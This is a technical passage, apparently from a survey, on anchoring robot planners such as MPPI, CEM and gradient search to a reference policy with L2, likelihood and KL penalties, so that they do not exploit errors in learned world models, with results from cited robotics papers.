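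In their analysis, the penalty also differs from the common practice of centring MPPI's samples on the policy's output at every update. Recentring discards the previous update's correction, and drawing more samples does not recover it. With the penalty, the samples stay centred on the planner's latest plan, so corrections add up until they reach the compromise. If the model is flawed, harmful corrections can add up in the same way.

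A very strong penalty also makes the average in MPPI noisier, because only the few samples nearest the reference get appreciable weight. $N$ weighted samples are equivalent to about $N/(1+\chi^2)$ equally weighted ones, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the weighted and the original distribution. At a divergence of 3, a planner that rates 128 plans is effectively averaging 32.

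Gradient refinement starts from one plan instead of comparing samples. It repeatedly changes the actions in the direction that raises predicted return fastest. The penalty adds $2w(A^{\text{ref}}-A)$ to that direction, which pulls the plan toward the reference like a spring. If the search starts at the reference, the pull is zero on the first step and grows as the plan moves away.

### Units, dimensions and steps

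The same penalty weight can be strict or lax depending on the units of each action dimension. Suppose recorded hand movements typically vary by 0.01 metres and gripper settings by 1. A typical variation then adds 0.0001 to the squared distance for the hand and 1 for the gripper, so the planner can move the hand well outside its usual range with little penalty. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation in the data removes this imbalance.

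The sum also grows with the length of the plan. If every action deviates by the same amount, doubling the horizon doubles the penalty. A return that sums rewards over steps grows too. But if the objective measures only the final distance to a goal, it doesn't grow with the horizon, so the same penalty weight is stricter for longer plans. Dividing the penalty by the number of entries in the plan prevents this, but the average can stay small even when one entry deviates a lot. In a plan of 80 numbers, moving one by nine standard deviations adds about the same penalty as moving all of them by one, because $9^2=81$. A hard bound on each number can rule out the first plan and allow the second.

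Even normalised squared distance ignores correlations between actions. Adding 0.1 to each of 20 successive hand movements in the same direction gives the same squared distance as alternately adding and subtracting 0.1, but the first displaces the hand by 2 and the second makes it shake in place. Crosby and colleagues account for these correlations in their CEM sampler. They compute the covariance of recorded 10-step action sequences, which have 60 numbers each in their main experiment, and find that 13 directions explain 98% of the variance. Their planner samples deviations from the policy's plan only along those directions, in proportion to how much the data vary along each. They report that this reduces exploitation of the world model but does not eliminate it. The matching penalty would be $(A-A^{\text{ref}})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(A-A^{\text{ref}})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance, so a deviation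 is penalised less if recorded behaviour often varies that way. Crosby and colleagues also leave the gripper command entirely to the policy, because it is nearly always fully open or fully closed and a Gaussian describes it poorly. Squared distance also suits this command poorly, because it penalises half-closing an open gripper less than closing it fully.

A planner can also give each step its own weight $w_h$. It could penalize the first actions most because it executes only the start of the plan, but prediction errors compound towards the end, which is a reason to penalize later actions more. The better choice depends on the model. Among the planners described below, those whose formulas are given in full average over the steps equally.

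### Anchored refinement in CriticJEPA

In *CriticJEPA*, a preprint on simulated tasks, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of running gradient search without an anchor, then built a planner that uses one. Their main task is AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The world model, H-JEPA, has three levels. The upper two plan subgoals, and the lowest plans the robot's movements. H-JEPA's standard planner improves plans with up to 90 gradient steps per level.

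At 720 saved states, they executed the plans after different numbers of steps and measured the squared distance, in the model's latent space, between where the robot ended and the current subgoal.

| Gradient steps | 0 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 25.3 | 23.0 | 22.8 | 23.4 |

Predicted error fell throughout, from 16.7 to 6.7, while true error fell by about 2, nearly all of it in the first ten steps. Optimism (here true minus predicted error) therefore rose from 8.6 to 16.7. The stall in true error is much milder than the decline on Wall, and even the plan after 90 steps is better than the starting plan.

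They then tested whether the same model could still be used to choose between plans. At 300 states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the plans' true order with the predicted order. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders agree and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | Best plan chosen (chance: 12.5%) | True error of chosen plan | Mean optimism |
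|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranks the recorded actions most accurately because they come from situations similar to the current one, but the plan it picks from them is still poor because they ignore the current goal. The proposals come from a generative network that turns random noise into action sequences. Liu and colleagues trained it on recorded segments, using the state each segment reached as its goal. The correlation of −0.03 arises partly because each of the eight searched plans had the lowest predicted cost among 100 starting points, which leaves little difference in predicted cost between them. The gap in mean optimism, 17.4 against 1.2, doesn't depend on ranking and is stronger evidence that the search moves plans into regions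 where the model is wrong.

CriticJEPA divides the work between sampling and gradients. It first samples a set of proposals from the generative network. It then refines each one with a few gradient steps on

$$C(A)+\frac{0.1}{n}\,\|A-A^{\text{prop}}\|^2$$

where $C$ is the predicted cost, $n$ is the number of entries in the plan, and $A^{\text{prop}}$ is the proposal from which that particular plan started. Finally, it selects the refined plan with the lowest $C$, without the anchor term. Each plan thus has its own reference, and a set of proposals that contains two different routes doesn't collapse into their average. Dropping the anchor at the end means that the selection doesn't charge a plan for having moved further than its rivals. If one plan has a predicted cost of 5 and an anchor charge of 3, and another has 6 and 0.5, the planner selects the first, although the second has the lower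 total.

The table below shows results on AntMaze with three separately trained world models. Compute is in trillions of operations per episode, and the second success column covers 50 tasks that Liu and colleagues generated after developing the method.

| Planner | Success | Success on new tasks | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's gradient search | 67.6% | 74.7% | 131.0 |
| A single proposal | 44.7% | 45.3% | 0.25 |
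| Best of many proposals, unrefined | 78.7% | 87.3% | 1.62 |
| Best of fewer proposals, 5 anchored steps | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.11 |

Selecting among proposals gives the largest improvement over using a single proposal, and it already beats the full search with about 1/80 of the compute. It also produces fewer impossible subgoals. On one of the models, 0.31% of subgoals decoded to positions inside a wall, compared with 2.31% under gradient search.

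Refinement further improves success on AntMaze and Push-T. On Push-T, success rises from 52.0% to 57.3% with a two-level model and from 18.7% to 22.7% with a three-level one. On Cube with a two-level model, a single proposal without any search solves every episode, as does selection alone, but the version with five refinement steps solves only 92%. That version also samples fewer proposals, but this is unlikely to explain the loss, since one proposal is enough. When the reference already solves every episode, even short anchored refinement cannot raise success and may lower it.

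Liu and colleagues varied the number of refinement steps, using one AntMaze model and a fixed number of proposals. The success rate was 84.0% without refinement, 94.7% with 2 steps, 93.3% with 5, 91.3% with 10 and 90.7% with 20. Each rate comes from 150 episodes. A few steps clearly helped, since 2 steps produced 16 more successes than no refinement. The evidence that more steps hurt is tentative, because 20 steps produced only 6 fewer successes than 2.

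They report no comparison of anchor weights and no run with the short refinement but no anchor. The weight also looks small. Moving every number in a plan by one normalised unit adds 0.1 to the objective in total, whereas the unanchored search lowered predicted error by 10. This comparison is rough because the objective covers the full horizon and the measured errors cover only the executed part. AdamW, the gradient method they use, takes steps of roughly constant size whatever the scale of the objective, so a small extra term barely changes its path. Good starting points and an early stop may therefore explain most of the anchored refinement's results, and the experiments can't separate those effects from the penalty.

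Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar failure in a two-level planner that uses CEM, and they handled it without a penalty. The upper level searches over compressed codes for stretches of actions, and the lower level pursues the predicted halfway point as its subgoal. On Push-T, codes from recorded behaviour gave errors of 0.081 at the predicted halfway point and 0.216 at the predicted end point. The codes that CEM chose gave a much smaller error at the end point (0.011) but a much larger one at the halfway point (0.347). Sampling the codes around recorded ones raised success from 38.7% to 48.7% for goals 50 steps away and from 15.3% to 32.7% for goals 75 steps away.

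### References for predicted states as well as actions

An L2 penalty can also apply to where a plan leads. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Joint World Action Models Through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization*, start from a network that generates a sequence of actions $A^{\text{ref}}$ together with the latent states $Z^{\text{ref}}$ it expects along the way. Their method, WATO, then solves

$$\min_A\;C(Z(A))+\frac{10}{H}\sum_h\|a_h-a^{\text{ref}}_h\|^2+\frac{0.1}{H}\sum_h\|z_h(A)-z^{\text{ref}}_h\|^2$$

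where $Z(A)$ is the world model's prediction for the actions $A$, and both distances use standardised units. Only the actions are free to vary. The state term charges an action change according to its predicted effect. Leaving aside the division by $H$, an action change of one unit costs 10 in the action term. If it moves the predicted state by 10 units away from a matching reference, the state term adds another 10, and if it moves the state by 0.1, the state term adds 0.001. This helps with small action changes that move the state far, provided that the model predicts the movement.

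The weights, 10 in WATO and 0.1 in CriticJEPA, are not enough to compare the two penalties. The weights differ by a factor of 100, but the penalties can differ by more. For a plan of five blocks with ten numbers each, moving every number one unit from the reference makes the action term 100 in WATO and 0.1 in CriticJEPA, a factor of 1,000. Even this difference doesn't establish which penalty keeps a plan closer to its reference, because the two methods score plans in different latent spaces.

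WATO solves this problem only during training, using a gradient-based optimiser, and adjusts the generating network so that the solutions reach the goal. When it controls the robot, the network generates eight plans and WATO uses the world model to pick one. Across seven simulated tasks with goals 25 steps away, average success was 79.9% for the network trained only to imitate, 85.7% with the action reference alone, 85.0% with the state reference alone and 91.7% with both. When Kim and Sreenath replaced the generated states with the world model's prediction for the reference actions, success was 87.9%. So the state penalty helps a little even without separate information about where to go, and more with it. These comparisons test how well the network learns and don't measure how well an anchored planner performs.

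In another test, closer to that question, they applied the anchored optimiser at run time to the plans of the purely imitative network. Average success rose from 79.9% to 90.3%, with gains of 3 to 15 percentage points on every task. A gradient planner without references reached 76.7% with the same world model, and CEM reached 65.0%. The unanchored planners also did not start from the network's plans, so the difference reflects both the better start and the penalty. Kim and Sreenath do not report a run with both weights at zero or a sweep over the weights. They also warn that a network trained through a world model can itself learn to exploit the model's errors.

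### Bounded corrections to a frozen policy

*Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a soft penalty with hard bounds. The planner leaves the policy unchanged and searches only for a correction $\Delta A$ to the policy's next eight actions. For each situation, a network predicts the trajectory $\bar Z$ that follows without correction and a matrix $F$ that describes how corrections change it, so the predicted trajectory is $\bar Z+F\Delta A$. The planner minimises the squared error between this trajectory and a target, plus a quadratic penalty on the size of the correction and on its variation from step to step. Each number in the correction also has an upper and a lower bound. This optimisation problem is a *quadratic program*, which standard solvers can solve to its optimum in milliseconds.

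Because the solver finds the optimum, a limited search can't provide accidental protection here. Whatever the model overrates within the bounds, the solver will find, and only the penalty and the bounds hold it back. Wang and colleagues give a reason to keep corrections small, which is a bound on the prediction error for a correction of size $c=\|\Delta A\|$:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\epsilon_0+\epsilon_F\,c+\frac{\kappa}{2}c^2$$

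Here $\epsilon_0$ is the error in the uncorrected trajectory, $\epsilon_F$ is the error in $F$ at zero correction, and $\kappa$ limits how quickly the true response bends away from a straight line. With $\epsilon_0=0.1$, $\epsilon_F=0.2$ and $\kappa=1$, the bound is 0.33 for a correction of size 0.5 and 2.5 for one of size 2. The last term grows with the square of the distance, as the optimism does in the drawer example, which gives some justification for a squared penalty beyond convenience. The first term remains even if the planner makes no correction. The bound also assumes that the response is smooth, which may not hold when a correction determines whether the robot touches an object.

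Wang and colleagues train the network on 256 to 512 episodes per task in which the policy acts with small random perturbations, so the training data include the kind of corrections that the planner will later consider. Across three simulated furniture-assembly tasks and Push-T, the planner's corrections raised average success from 27.1% to 57.0%. On the table-assembly task, success rose from 6.3% to 42.7%, so a policy that nearly always fails can still be a useful reference. An alternative planner, which takes 24 gradient steps through a conventional nonlinear model, averaged 45.6% and took 439 milliseconds per control step, compared with 4.2 for the original planner. Both planners obey the same bounds, so the difference in their results comes from their models and optimisers. Wang and colleagues report no test with looser bounds or without the penalty.

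## When is the reference policy's likelihood a better measure of closeness?

Squared distance penalises deviations of the same size equally wherever they occur, but recorded behaviour rarely varies so evenly. A hand reaching for a drawer can take many paths through free space but has to arrive precisely at the handle. A car can pass an obstacle on either side but cannot drive through it. The reference policy's likelihood can reflect both patterns if the policy has learned them.

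The *log-likelihood penalty* is minus the log of the plan's probability density under the reference. For a policy that chooses one action at a time, it is a sum over steps:

$$D(A,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid\hat s_h)$$

The planner maximises $\hat J(A)-\beta D(A,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as before. The learned model predicts every state $\hat s_h$ after the first, so its errors can also make the penalty wrong, unless the reference policy outputs the whole action sequence at once.

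### Gaussian references

Suppose the reference is Gaussian, with mean $\mu(s)$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for each of the $k$ numbers in an action. The charge for one step is then

$$-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\|a-\mu(s)\|^2}{2\sigma(s)^2}+k\ln\sigma(s)+\text{constant}$$

If $\sigma$ is the same in every state, only the first term matters, and it is an L2 penalty with weight $w=\beta/(2\sigma^2)$. The reference action is $\mu(\hat s_h)$, so after a deviation the planner compares the next action with what the policy would do from the new state, not with the original reference plan.

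If $\sigma$ depends on the state, the plan can move further where recorded behaviour varied. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in free space and 0.05 at the handle, changing one number by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.02 in free space and 2 at the handle. This is a sensible way to guard against model errors when the model is trained on the same recordings, because they contain varied actions in free space and almost none at the handle.

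The second term also has an unwanted effect, because it favors plans that stay longer where the policy is precise. With four numbers per action, the penalty for each step at the handle is $4\ln10\approx9.2$ lower than for a step in free space, even if the plan follows the policy's mean in both places. Measuring each action's log-density relative to the highest log-density in that state removes this difference.

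### One plan or a distribution of plans

The likelihood of one plan is not the same thing as the KL divergence between two distributions of plans. For a planner that draws its plans from a distribution $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{A\sim p}\left[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\right]-\mathcal H(p)$$

where $\mathcal H(p)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out $p$ is. The first term is the average log-likelihood penalty. The second rewards the planner for keeping its options open. For a single plan with continuous actions, the entropy is minus infinity and so the KL divergence is infinite, while the log-likelihood penalty stays finite.

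The KL penalty and the likelihood penalty are still closely related. The distribution over plans that maximises average predicted return minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\exp(\hat J(A)/\beta)$. A KL-based planner samples from this distribution, while a planner with the likelihood penalty chooses the plan at the distribution's peak.

How well a KL term protects against model errors also depends on its reference distribution. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes its planner as KL-regularised, but the starting distribution is a Gaussian that provides exploration, so staying close to it doesn't keep a plan close to recorded behaviour.

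### Two routes around an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle is at sideways position 0, and recorded drivers pass it at −1 or +1 equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each route. The drivers' average position is then 0, where the obstacle is.

| Position | Squared distance from the average | Log-density below its value on a route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the obstacle) | 0 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.1 |
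| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 1 (a route) | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.1 |

A penalty on squared distance from the average is zero for driving into the obstacle and positive for both safe routes. With the log-likelihood penalty and $\beta=1$, the planner would choose the middle only if the model overrated it by more than 11.8 relative to the safe routes.

This works only if the density has two peaks. A single Gaussian fitted to the same drivers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.02, so its likelihood is highest at the obstacle.

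The comparison is also unfair to squared distance, which doesn't have to be measured from the average. CriticJEPA measures it from a plan that the generative network produced, and here such a plan would usually lie on one of the routes. With $w=1/(2\times0.2^2)=12.5$, moving from the route at +1 to the obstacle adds a penalty of 12.5, about the same as under the likelihood. But switching to the equally good route at −1 adds a penalty of 50, compared with zero under the likelihood.

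Being free to switch routes without penalty helps little if the planner can't get from one to the other. Gradient search moves in small steps, so it has to pass through the low-density region between the routes. MPPI can still average plans from both routes and execute the result.

### Imitative models for driving

The log-likelihood penalty predates most of the planners described so far. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, trained a probability density on 25 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator and used it to plan towards goals. The density is over the car's positions for the next four seconds, represented as 40 points on the ground plane, and does not include actions. A separate controller turns the chosen positions into steering and throttle.

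The model is a *normalizing flow*, an invertible function that turns random noise into a trajectory whose density can be calculated exactly. Each position has a Gaussian distribution, and its mean is the point the car would reach at its current velocity plus a learned correction. The correction and the spread depend on the scene and on the positions so far. A small early swerve therefore changes the mean of every later step, so the distribution over whole trajectories can include two distinct routes even though each step is Gaussian.

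For a trajectory $S$, a scene $\phi$ and a goal $\mathcal G$, the planner maximises

$$\log q(S\mid\phi)+\log p(\mathcal G\mid S,\phi)$$

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals the log-probability of the trajectory given the goal, up to a constant. The first term is the imitation density. The second term replaces predicted return and is high for trajectories that reach the goal.

In a town that had other traffic and was not in the training data, the version that aims for any of several waypoints completed all its drives and spent 0.11% of its time in the wrong lane. A planner with the same sensor data and waypoints, but a learned dynamics model and a hand-built obstacle cost, completed 48% and spent 20.6% of its time in the wrong lane. This is weak evidence about model exploitation, because the comparison planner couldn't detect lanes and its cost lacked knowledge that the imitation density supplied.

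Two smaller tests, with ten drives per town, show more directly how the terms trade off. In one, Rhinehart and colleagues placed every waypoint on the wrong side of the road. The car still completed every drive in the training town, with 0.34% of its time in the wrong lane, and 70% of drives in the new town, with 3.16%. They had to loosen the goal term so that the density could outweigh it. In the other test, they added a penalty for simulated potholes, which the training data didn't contain. In the training town, the car hit 10 of 230 potholes instead of 177, but it drove in the wrong lane 1.53% of the time instead of never, and completed 90% of its drives instead of all of them. So a planner that uses a density can still adopt new behaviour if another term favours it strongly enough.

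A term's influence on the choice of plan depends on how much it differs between plans, so averages can't establish which term dominates. Over about 8,000 planning rounds, the density term averaged 104 and the goal term −4, and Rhinehart and colleagues take this to show that the density mostly dominates. But a log-density depends on the units. Expressing the 80 coordinates in centimetres instead of metres would lower the 104 by $80\ln100\approx368$ without changing the ranking of any two plans.

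### Denoising autoencoders

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) directly addresses planners that exploit a learned dynamics model. Its density covers short windows of observations and actions together. The data come from everything the agent has done so far instead of from a cloned expert, so the penalty measures how unfamiliar a plan is given the agent's past experience.

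They never compute the density itself. A *denoising autoencoder* is a network $g$ that learns to restore recorded data after someone has added random noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, the best possible restoration of a corrupted point $x$ is

$$g(x)=x+\sigma_n^2\,\nabla\log p(x)$$

where $p$ is the density of the corrupted data. The change $g(x)-x$ therefore points towards higher density. For data with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and noise with a variance of 0.25, the best restoration of $x=2$ is 1.6. Boney and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared change, $\|g(x)-x\|^2$, from predicted return.

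They first tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, where the planner had to raise production quickly. Without the penalty, gradient search moved the valves abruptly and broke the pressure limit, although the model had predicted an acceptable outcome. With the penalty, the plant reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under a hand-designed controller.

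They then tried the penalty on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with an ensemble of dynamics models. CEM's average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967. Gradient search failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. These averages cover five episodes with each of three trained ensembles, and the reported spread is around 3,000, so the gain for CEM is uncertain, while the gain for gradient search is clearer.

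When the agent started from scratch, the penalty sped up learning in the first few episodes, but on the harder tasks performance stopped improving after about ten episodes. Boney and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of exploration, since the penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour that the model could learn from.

In the two-route example, reducing the squared change can move a plan towards the obstacle. With noise of 0.1, the best denoiser leaves a point at the obstacle's centre where it is, because the pulls from the two routes cancel. The penalty is therefore 0 there, 0.030 at a position of 0.1, 0.010 at 0.5 and 0 again on the route. Within about 0.11 of the centre, lowering the penalty moves the plan towards the centre, whereas following the direction $g(x)-x$ would move it away. Boney and colleagues also tried following that direction, but saw no benefit over the simpler penalty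 on their tasks.

### Energy-based models

Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, addressed a related problem. A planner such as CEM compares the values of plans, and the denoising error is not a measure of density. They trained a network to output an *energy* $E(x)$, which defines the density as

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $x$ is a transition, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to 1. It is usually intractable, but it is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect which plan the planner chooses. The planner only has to subtract a multiple of the energy from predicted return. With an energy for actions given a state, the constant would differ between states and wouldn't cancel. Training makes the energy's slope match the denoising formula, so the network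 learns differences in energy as well as the direction in which it falls. A correct energy is high at the obstacle between two routes.

On the same Half-Cheetah ensembles, CEM with the energy penalty averaged 13,052, which is 85 above the autoencoder's result. This difference is well within the spread, so it doesn't show that either density is better.

Neither penalty helped the already trained ensembles on Cartpole, Reacher and Pusher, which Boney, Kannala and Ilin describe as having low-dimensional actions. That description fits Cartpole, which has one action dimension, but Reacher and Pusher have seven, more than Half-Cheetah's six. A simpler possibility is that the search found few harmful errors on those tasks for the penalty to prevent.

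### Actions, states or both

The methods put different things under the name of likelihood:

| Reference | What its density covers | Given |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | The next action or actions | The current state |
| Imitative model | Future positions | The scene and past positions |
| Denoising autoencoder | Windows of observations and actions | Nothing |
| Energy-based model | A state, an action and the next state | Nothing |

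The log-density of a whole transition splits into three parts:

$$\log p(s,a,s')=\log p(s)+\log p(a\mid s)+\log p(s'\mid s,a)$$

A cloned policy provides only the middle part. If a plan drifts into an unfamiliar state and then does what the policy would do there, the policy's likelihood doesn't penalize the plan for entering that state. The first part does, and the third penalizes a predicted outcome that doesn't fit the action.

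Covering states has a drawback because during planning those states come from the model, and Tian and colleagues found that the predicted end of a failing plan can look as familiar as a real image. The imitative model largely avoids this problem because the planner chooses positions directly and the controller tracks them, without a learned dynamics model in between.

It also matters what the action density is conditioned on. If the state leaves out velocity and past actions, a policy conditioned only on the current state can't distinguish a steady push from shaking. In *Rethinking Actions*, Yang, Ai and colleagues (2026) found that consecutive expert actions on Push-T differed by 0.35 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.17 after random shuffling within each episode. Their Gaussian reference therefore also receives up to 32 past actions. In one test, success was 2% without any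 past actions, 60% with only the latest and 81% with all 32, though they hid the past actions without retraining, which exaggerates the difference. They use the reference to start CEM's search and add no penalty for departing from it.

### Flow and diffusion policies

Many recent robot policies can represent several routes. A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action sequence remains. A *flow-matching policy* learns a velocity that transforms noise into actions. Either could be used for a likelihood penalty, but computing a plan's exact likelihood takes a lot of computation, typically solving a differential equation for every candidate.

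Diffusion policies give partial information about an action's likelihood. Each denoising step is Gaussian, so its likelihood is easy to compute, and *DiWA* (2025) uses these likelihoods to fine-tune a policy inside a world model. However, many series of steps can end in the same action, so the likelihood of one series is not the likelihood of the final action.

The gradient of the log-density is easier to get because a diffusion policy learns it. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) explains that a planner can add a world model's objective to this gradient during denoising. The combined direction raises both predicted return and likelihood, so this method is closely related to the earlier denoising autoencoder method.

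Other planners from 2026 use the policy to generate candidates instead. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) searches over the noise that a flow policy turns into actions, and *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) does the same with a diffusion policy. In *FlowMPC* (2026), MPPI refines a flow policy's trajectories and succeeds more often than the policy alone on both tasks tested. None of these results isolates the effect of a likelihood penalty, so the direct evidence for the penalty still comes mainly from the experiments of 2018 and 2019.

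Penalizing unusual noise can fail to penalize unlikely actions. Suppose a flow maps one standard normal number to the sideways position in the two-route example. If the function is continuous and increasing, it must pass through position 0 between the routes, and by symmetry it does so when the noise is 0. The most likely noise value therefore decodes to the obstacle. Random sampling rarely lands there, because only noise within 0.008 of zero gives a position between −0.5 and 0.5, but a search can find it. The exact likelihood includes a correction for how strongly the function stretches the noise, and this correction gives the obstacle a low likelihood.

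### Where the likelihood misleads

A density is also learned, so a planner can exploit its errors. Suppose the policy should have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some state, but the state is unfamiliar and the network outputs 1. For a deviation of 0.5, the squared term is then 0.125 instead of 12.5, and the $\ln\sigma$ term adds back only 2.3, so the penalty is weakest where it is most needed. Boney and colleagues recognised this danger but argued that a planner wouldn't exploit an autoencoder's errors, because an autoencoder models the gradient of the log-density. The zero penalty at the obstacle is a counterexample, at least for the squared version that they used. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) replaced the single imitative model with an ensemble, so that the planner can detect unfamiliar scenes.

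A network can also be too confident. If a clone has learned a standard deviation of 0.05 where the demonstrators' was 0.2, the penalty for a useful change of 0.2 is 8 instead of 0.5. This can happen when the network has nearly memorised a few demonstrations, or when the demonstrations are scripted and hardly vary. A low likelihood then reflects how narrow the demonstrations are and doesn't establish that the change is bad. It may still be a fair warning that the dynamics model is unreliable there, since its training data contained no other actions either.

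Rhinehart and colleagues' data suggest roughly how often good plans look unlikely. They called a plan unreliable if its planning score was more than one standard deviation below the average score for plans to places where the expert went. On 1,650 test scenes, this rule flagged 97.5% of plans to points off the road, but it also flagged 10.6% of plans to the expert's actual position and 26.2% of plans to ordinary waypoints 20 metres ahead on the route.

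Finally, the most likely plan can be unlike anything in the recordings. Suppose a demonstrator pauses with probability 0.6 and pulls with probability 0.4 at each of 20 steps. The most likely plan is to pause 20 times, which the demonstrator does about once in 27,000 attempts. Each plan with 12 pauses and 8 pulls is about 26 times less likely, but there are 125,970 such plans, and the demonstrator follows one of them in 18% of attempts. A strong likelihood penalty therefore pushes the planner towards pausing at every step, which never opens the drawer.

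The same thing happens with continuous actions. In a Gaussian over 80 independent numbers, the log-density of a typical sample is about 40 below the peak, so the penalty pulls plans much closer to the mean than recorded plans are. One remedy is to penalize a plan only by how far its log-likelihood falls below a floor, such as Rhinehart and colleagues' threshold of one standard deviation below the average. Plans above the floor then receive no penalty, and the planner chooses between them by predicted return.

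## How do the planner's own sampling settings keep it near the reference?

A planner can stay near a reference policy without a penalty in its objective if it samples plans around that policy. It can choose only among the plans it samples, and few of those will be far from the reference. For MPPI, sampling this way amounts to a KL penalty.

### The KL penalty inside MPPI's weights

Let $q_i$ be the weight of proposal $i$ before the planner rates it, which is $1/N$ for $N$ proposals. MPPI's weights are then

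$$p^*_i=\frac{q_i\exp(\hat J(A_i)/\lambda)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_jq_j\exp(\hat J(A_j)/\lambda)$$

Solving for the predicted return gives $\hat J(A_i)=\lambda\ln(p^*_i/q_i)+\lambda\ln Z$. For any weighting $p$, it follows that

$$\sum_ip_i\hat J(A_i)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^*)$$

Only the last term on the right depends on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the left side has a unique maximum at $p=p^*$. MPPI's weights therefore maximise predicted return minus the temperature $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the proposals. *Laguerre-MPPI* (2026) gives the same proof for continuous distributions, with costs in place of returns.

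Take four plans with predicted returns of 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Temperature | Weight of the best plan | Average predicted return | KL from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.62 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.49 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 1.23 |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.39 |

At a temperature of 1, the penalised objective is $2.49-0.44=2.05$. It would be 1.5 with equal weights and $3-1.39=1.61$ with all the weight on the best plan.

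The temperature has the same units as the return, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes for costs. Multiplying every reward by 10 without changing the temperature therefore makes the pull toward the reference policy ten times weaker.

### Where the proposals come from

In the original derivation by Williams and colleagues, the base distribution is usually centred on a command of zero, so the KL term penalises control effort. To keep the planner close to a policy, an engineer has to centre the samples on the policy's plan.

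If the planner samples from $q$ but its objective measures KL divergence from a different base distribution $p_0$, each sample's weight strictly needs an extra factor of $p_0/q$. Suppose both distributions are Gaussians over a single action with a standard deviation of 1, with the base centred on 0 and the samples centred on the policy's action, 2. If the model rates every plan equally, the corrected weights give an average action of 0 and the uncorrected weights give 2. The correction therefore removes the pull towards the policy that was meant to keep the planner near it. *Biased-MPPI* (2024) redefines the cost so that the factor cancels, and its optimum then trades off the original cost against $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the sampling distribution.

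The spread of the samples matters as much as the temperature. Suppose the samples for one action are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicted return rises with slope $g$. With many samples, MPPI's average lands at $\mu+g\sigma^2/\lambda$. An L2 penalty with weight

$$w=\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}$$

would choose the same action. At a temperature of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 2, and a standard deviation of 1 to a weight of 0.5. Doubling the spread therefore weakens the anchor by a factor of four.

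Using a finite number of samples also limits how far the planner can move from the mean in one round. With a slope of 10, a temperature of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives a shift of 2.5. But the furthest of 256 samples in that direction is only about 1.4 from the mean on average, and a weighted average of the samples can't lie beyond it, however high the model's scores for more distant actions are.

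### Best-of-N

As the temperature approaches zero, MPPI puts all its weight on the proposal with the highest predicted return. It then becomes *best-of-N*, which samples $N$ plans from the reference and executes the one with the highest predicted return. Random shooting is best-of-N with a reference that contains no information about the task.

Even this hardest form of search can go only so far. In a single search, its weights have a KL divergence of $\ln N$ from equal weights, and over many repetitions with fresh samples, the distribution of executed plans moves less than that. If $u$ is the share of the reference's plans that have a lower predicted return than a given plan, best-of-N multiplies that plan's probability density by $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives a divergence of

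$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

from the reference policy, assuming no ties. This is 0.64 for 4 samples and 4.55 for 256.

Best-of-$N$ executes any kind of plan at most $N$ times as often as the reference produces it, however large the model's errors are. If the reference produces some kind of bad plan once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-256 executes one at most 2.56% of the time, even if the model predicts an enormous return for every such plan. A soft penalty on distance gives no such guarantee, because a large enough error outweighs it. The guarantee is useless for common mistakes, because the limit is above 100% for a bad plan that the reference produces once in 100 attempts. It also covers only plans that the planner sampled, so it doesn't apply to MPPI's averages.

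### Why repeated rounds loosen the anchor

Most planners sample in more than one round before they act. In the second round, they sample around the result of the first, so the implicit penalty measures distance from that result instead of from the reference.

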